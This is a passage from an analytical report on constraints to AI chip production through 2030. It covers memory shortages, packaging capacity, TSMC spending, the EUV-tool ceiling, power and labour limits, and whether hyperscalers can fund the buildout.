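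AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Nvidia's Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. Converting a production line to HBM can therefore take ordinary DRAM away from data centres that use AI chips.

The amount of HBM per chip keeps rising. SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin, and Amazon's and Google's custom chips to move from eight-die stacks to twelve-die stacks. Nvidia has also asked for faster HBM4 than suppliers can easily make, so more of their output fails to qualify.

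Weak sales of phones and PCs could free some memory for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would release about 3.5 billion gigabytes, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But each gigabyte of HBM takes the manufacturing capacity of three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory, so the result would be about 0.9 to 1.2 billion gigabytes of HBM, or 20 to 27% of demand. That is still enough for 3 to 4 million Rubins, several times the number that a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers would make. If consumer demand fell sharply, N3 would probably run out before memory did. However, SemiAnalysis's base case is a fall of only 10 to 15%, and it thinks memory makers have already planned for that.

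### How long do memory makers expect the shortage to last?

All three large suppliers reported record results in autumn 2026 and told investors that memory would stay scarce. The table summarises their plans, using Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) and Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) for SK Hynix, 권 for Samsung, and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) for Micron.

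| | Already committed | Next supply | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Over half of all capacity for 2027 and 2028 | M15X factory at full capacity by end of 2026; first phase of Yongin in 2027; Indiana HBM plant in late 2029 | Demand above supply through 2030 |
| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | HBM4E production from first half of 2027 | Still tight in 2028 |
| Micron | The vast majority of HBM for 2027 | Idaho factories in mid-2027 and late 2028; Japan in second half of 2028; New York in 2030 | Tighter in 2027 and 2028, no date for balance |

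Micron expects the industry's DRAM output, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in each of 2027 and 2028. Micron's dates may also slip. In late November, the president of its Japanese subsidiary said the company would move equipment into the new Hiroshima factory in the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. A factory usually takes some months to start shipping in volume after it receives its equipment.

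New generations of HBM will use up some of the new capacity. Samsung said that HBM4E and HBM5 need larger dies and more steps to lay down metal wiring than earlier generations, which limits how many of them its lines can produce. By the third quarter of 2026, HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue.

Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that SK Hynix has brought forward the timeline for its Yongin site by 12 years, and that the company says even this will not meet the demand it projects for AI memory.

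Prices are better evidence of a memory shortage than memory makers' own forecasts, because the makers benefit when customers expect a lasting shortage and sign long contracts. Micron's DRAM revenue rose 27% in one quarter while the number of bits it shipped rose only about 5%, Evertiq reports, so most of the increase came from higher prices. SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Micron's customers now get only about half the DRAM they ask for, but the true shortfall could be smaller because buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

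Some investors think the shortage will end much sooner. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that they were starting to ask whether record spending on AI data centres would eventually lead to too much DRAM. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that slow data centre construction and doubts about returns would curb AI spending.

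2028 is a plausible date for a glut, since several of the new factories open around then. Long contracts make a sudden collapse less likely. Customers under Micron's 26 agreements must pay whether or not they take the memory, and they have committed $32 billion, most of it in cash deposits.

The cause of a memory glut would matter more for chip production than its date. If memory becomes plentiful because the new factories open early, it stops limiting output and more chips get made, but if the cause is cloud companies cutting their orders, fewer chips will be made.

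### Is packaging still scarce?

TSMC has expanded packaging quickly. In May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, Reuters reports, or about 19-fold over the five years. It also projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026. That is 82% a year, so packaging has roughly kept pace with demand for the dies.

Outside estimates for the next two years vary widely. Industry figures collected by Epoch AI put capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from about 70,000 a year earlier. Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. TSMC has not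 confirmed any of these monthly figures, but the 2027 figure is consistent with its own forecast of 80% annual growth, which would bring capacity to about 227,000 by the end of that year.

Designers can also get packaging elsewhere, which they can't easily do for N3 wafers. ASE and Amkor, two packaging contractors, have taken on CoWoS work before, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200s meant for China. Intel has a rival process called EMIB. Chiam and colleagues say Google is adopting it for TPUs and Amazon for Trainium, to different degrees.

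Even so, Chen said in July 2026 that CoWoS supply was still tight. Packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers, who feared late deliveries. SemiAnalysis argues that some of the tightness is deliberate, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, and extra lines would have nothing to package. If that is right, CoWoS can stay nearly full for years without limiting production, and reports that it is sold out are weak evidence that packaging is the limit.

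Counting wafers will also overstate how many chips TSMC can package as the packages get bigger. Its largest CoWoS package in mass production covers 5.5 reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports a yield of 98% for this size and plans for a 14-reticle version in 2028 that can hold 20 stacks of HBM. The larger package takes 2.5 times the area, so each wafer would hold at most 40% as many. Each package would have more computing power, which would make up for some or all of the loss, but it would need a lot of HBM.

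## How far can production grow by 2030, and who will pay for it?

The shortage of N3 wafers can ease only as new factories open, and TSMC is building many of them. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. It spent about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024 and about $40 billion in 2025, according to *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. TSMC won't yet give a figure for 2027, but Wallstreetcn published analysts' estimates with its transcript of the company's October earnings call: $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS and an average of $75 billion in Bloomberg's survey.

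TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, though Wallstreetcn's summary of the call gives the figure as nearly 25 projects. It expects its yearly capacity for N2, the generation after N3, to more than double in 2027. It is also adding N3 factories, although it normally stops expanding a process once capacity reaches its target.

| New N3 factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
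| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Meanwhile, TSMC is converting N5 equipment to N3. It is also in talks about running production at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build.

### Why new spending takes years to produce wafers

Most of the money TSMC spends on new factories in 2026 will produce no wafers before 2028. Patel says a factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. The most important machines arrive 12 to 18 months after the order, and engineers then need months to install them and raise the yield. Epoch AI allows about two years for a major upgrade of an existing factory and four to five years for a new one, including permits. So TSMC's output in 2026 depends largely on the $30 billion it budgeted in each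 of 2023 and 2024.

The larger budgets should speed up capacity growth towards the end of the decade. If spending reaches $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, it will have grown by an average of 37 to 50% a year since 2025. If capacity again grew a little over half as fast as spending, as Epoch AI found for 2014 to 2023, wafer capacity would grow by roughly 20 to 27% a year. That estimate may be too high, because the newest processes and the American factories cost more per wafer.

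Patel thinks companies throughout the supply chain have been too cautious. In his account, AI labs know how many chips they need, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and some suppliers further down plan for half. Chip manufacturers have been through several booms and busts, and they keep telling SemiAnalysis that its forecasts are too high. Their caution makes some sense, because a manufacturer that overbuilds is left with an idle factory, while much of the profit from extra chips goes to Nvidia and the cloud companies.

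TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered this kind of criticism in October by describing how the company checks demand. It plans capacity with its customers and their customers, and it now sends staff to see whether American data centres are being built and have power. Wei said their reports were good and that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. The company is still planning cautiously for 2027 because higher component prices are hurting sales of consumer devices. It also said equipment was in short supply, so a bigger budget might not have bought much more capacity.

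### Patel's ceiling from EUV tools

The scarcest equipment is the EUV machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and they cost $300 million to $400 million each. Patel expects them to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029.

He starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, counting only the power that the servers draw. The number of passes through an EUV tool follows from that:

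| | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 1.1 million (20 per wafer) |
| N5 logic and DRAM | 6,000 and 170,000 | about 0.9 million (about 5 per wafer) |
| Total | 231,000 | about 2 million |

A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of AI chips a year therefore takes about 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 tools in March 2026. Patel expected ASML to ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 700 tools could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts Patel expected to come online in 2026.

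Converting this to H100e requires estimates of how many Rubins a gigawatt can power and how many H100s each Rubin is worth. SemiAnalysis's figure of 0.7 million Rubins from 109,000 N3 wafers implies about 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt, or 2.8 kilowatts for each Rubin and its share of processors and networking. Patel estimates that Rubin is about five times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. But Rubin is built mainly for lower-precision arithmetic, and he also describes it as about three times as fast as Blackwell, which would make it worth about 7.5 H100e. On these figures, 200 gigawatts comes to 350 million to 530 million H100e a year, or 27 to 41 times sales in 2025.

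By 2030 the newest chips will be better than Rubin. If performance per unit of chip area improves by a factor of 1.35 each year from 2027, as Dean assumed, and newer processes need no more EUV passes per wafer, the ceiling rises to between 870 million and 1.3 billion. Extending recent growth to 2030 gave yearly sales of 670 million to 1.27 billion. If every EUV tool were used only for AI chips, the tools would therefore allow the slower growth path and perhaps the faster one.

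Patel himself says that AI won't get all of ASML's tools, because phones, PCs and ordinary memory will still need some. Making 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year would take about 12 million N3 and N5 wafers, compared with the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that went into all chips shipped in 2025. Wafer output would have to grow about 30% a year for five years, and all of it would have to go to AI. If output grows 20 to 27% a year, as TSMC's spending suggests, and other products keep a third of the wafers, AI gets enough for about 90 to 120 gigawatts a year. This estimate isn't independent of Patel's, since TSMC needs ASML's tools to fill its factories.

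Patel's schedule for ASML already looks too low. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV tools. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected planned supply in 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

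Faster shipments would not raise the 2030 ceiling much, because most of the tools in use that year will have shipped earlier. If ASML keeps shipping 110 tools a year after 2028, the total comes to about 755 tools, or 215 gigawatts. If shipments keep growing 30% a year, ASML ships 186 tools in 2030, nearly double Patel's figure, and the ceiling is about 250 gigawatts. Even that estimate is high, because a tool delivered late in 2030 will be used little that year.

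Faster tools could raise production as much as additional tools. For simplicity, Patel left out gains in speed, but he expects light-source power to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts, and ASML is selling more upgrades for installed machines. If the average tool ran 30% faster, 700 tools would be enough for 260 gigawatts.

ASML can't easily double its output. Each tool needs about 18 near-perfect mirrors from Zeiss, a German optics company. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there make them. The light source comes from San Diego and another major part from Connecticut, and each has its own long chain of suppliers. Chipmakers could go back to 7-nanometre processes, which can work without EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but the chips would be much less efficient. Running new chips at twice the power might get 20% more performance out of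 the same wafers, so a limit in gigawatts doesn't exactly determine the limit on computing power.

### Power, labour and lead times

Epoch AI expected in 2024 that power would limit training runs before chips did. Patel disagrees, mainly because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. By his estimate, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. Data centre owners can therefore afford generators that cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for the most efficient gas turbines. Patel's list of options includes ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries, and he counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone. He also thinks that adding enough batteries and backup plants to cover the hottest days could free about 20% of the American grid's capacity for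 data centres, though the regulation would be difficult.

This is a good argument that the price of power won't stop anyone, but a weaker one that there will be enough power. A fifth of the roughly one-terawatt American grid is 200 gigawatts, which would run only one year's chips at Dylan Patel's ceiling. Construction workers could also run short, and he calls labour a huge constraint. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put the workforce at OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at about 5,000. At that rate, 200 gigawatts would take more than 800,000 people, which is about Dwarkesh Patel's count of all the electricians in the United States. Dylan Patel expects companies to need fewer workers on site as factories in Asia ship larger parts of data centres ready-made.

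Chip factories also need skilled workers. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt considered a large expansion of chip manufacturing plausible, but concluded that a shortage of these workers makes a cumulative compute capacity above 1e36 FLOP by 2034 unlikely. One H100 running at its 8-bit peak for a year performs about 6e22 operations, so reaching that limit would take about 16 trillion H100s working for a year. If chip sales grew 2.5 times a year until 2034, all the AI chips in the world running at peak speed would perform less than a hundredth of that. This limit makes some very fast scenarios for AI unlikely, but it does not constrain production in 2030.

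Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow growth much sooner. It expects companies to expand in steps, waiting to see what each larger system earns before they pay for the next. Bigger steps take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, but building a data centre takes a year or two and building a chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When it made this estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of their chips.

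So far the companies haven't waited to know the returns before committing money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet as having $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Patel says Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI has since reported that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year, faster than when Epoch made the argument. Epoch acknowledged that lead times might shrink, citing xAI's Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days. But no one has built a chip factory that fast, and companies that commit before they know the returns have more to lose if the returns disappoint.

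### Can the buyers afford it?

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, including the chips. At that price, 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect them to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027. Unless a gigawatt becomes much cheaper, buyers will run out of money long before ASML's tools limit them.

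Fitzgerald gives the four largest companies' plans for 2026 as follows:

| Capital spending in 2026 | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four companies together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft had lowered its spending plan from $175 billion because outside suppliers of data centre capacity were late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars.

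After 2027, the analysts' spending forecasts in Vanguard's chart stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year for the rest of the decade. If spending stayed that flat, the computing power sold each year could grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar. Patel estimates that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising prices by 50 to 100%, so performance per dollar grows 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, compared with recent growth in computing power of 2.5 times a year. But analysts have been poor at forecasting this spending even a few months ahead. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

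It is harder to see where the cash would come from. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending had grown about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, had grown about 23% a year. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) puts capital spending for the first nine months of the year at $556.9 billion and operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow before in records going back to 2011.

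Epoch AI's trends implied that capital spending would exceed operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta later that year, but Fitzgerald reports that it already did at both companies in the third quarter. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and stocking up on TPU systems for sale. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion of operating cash flow left after capital spending.

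Crossing the line doesn't force the companies to stop. All five are profitable, and they have cut share buybacks by 83% from the year before. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017. Meta is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease starting in 2028 and 2029. In an August study listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* pages, Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

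A rough calculation suggests that the hyperscalers can fund the current growth in spending through 2027 but not through 2030. Their operating cash flow is running at about $720 billion a year. If it grows 23%, it will reach about $890 billion in 2027, about $200 billion less than the $1.1 trillion they would spend. Companies of this size can probably borrow that much. If both trends continued to 2030, spending would be about $6.5 trillion and cash flow $1.7 trillion, and lenders are unlikely to cover the difference every year. Either AI revenue makes cash flow grow much faster or spending growth slows well before then. Google's cloud sales doubled in a year, which is a sign of faster revenue growth. But Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported those results, partly because its search business had slowed. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling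 shares.

As the hyperscalers borrow more, chipmakers' orders depend more on interest rates and on lenders' opinion of AI. If orders fell in 2027, most of the factories due to open by 2028 would probably still open, since TSMC will already have paid for much of the construction and equipment. Phone and PC makers would get some of the wafers they are losing now. TSMC would save money by leaving new cleanrooms partly empty and delaying tool orders, which would reduce output mostly in 2029 and 2030. If AI demand then recovered, TSMC would again need about two years to catch up, so even a short slump in 2027 or 2028 could mean fewer chips in 2030.
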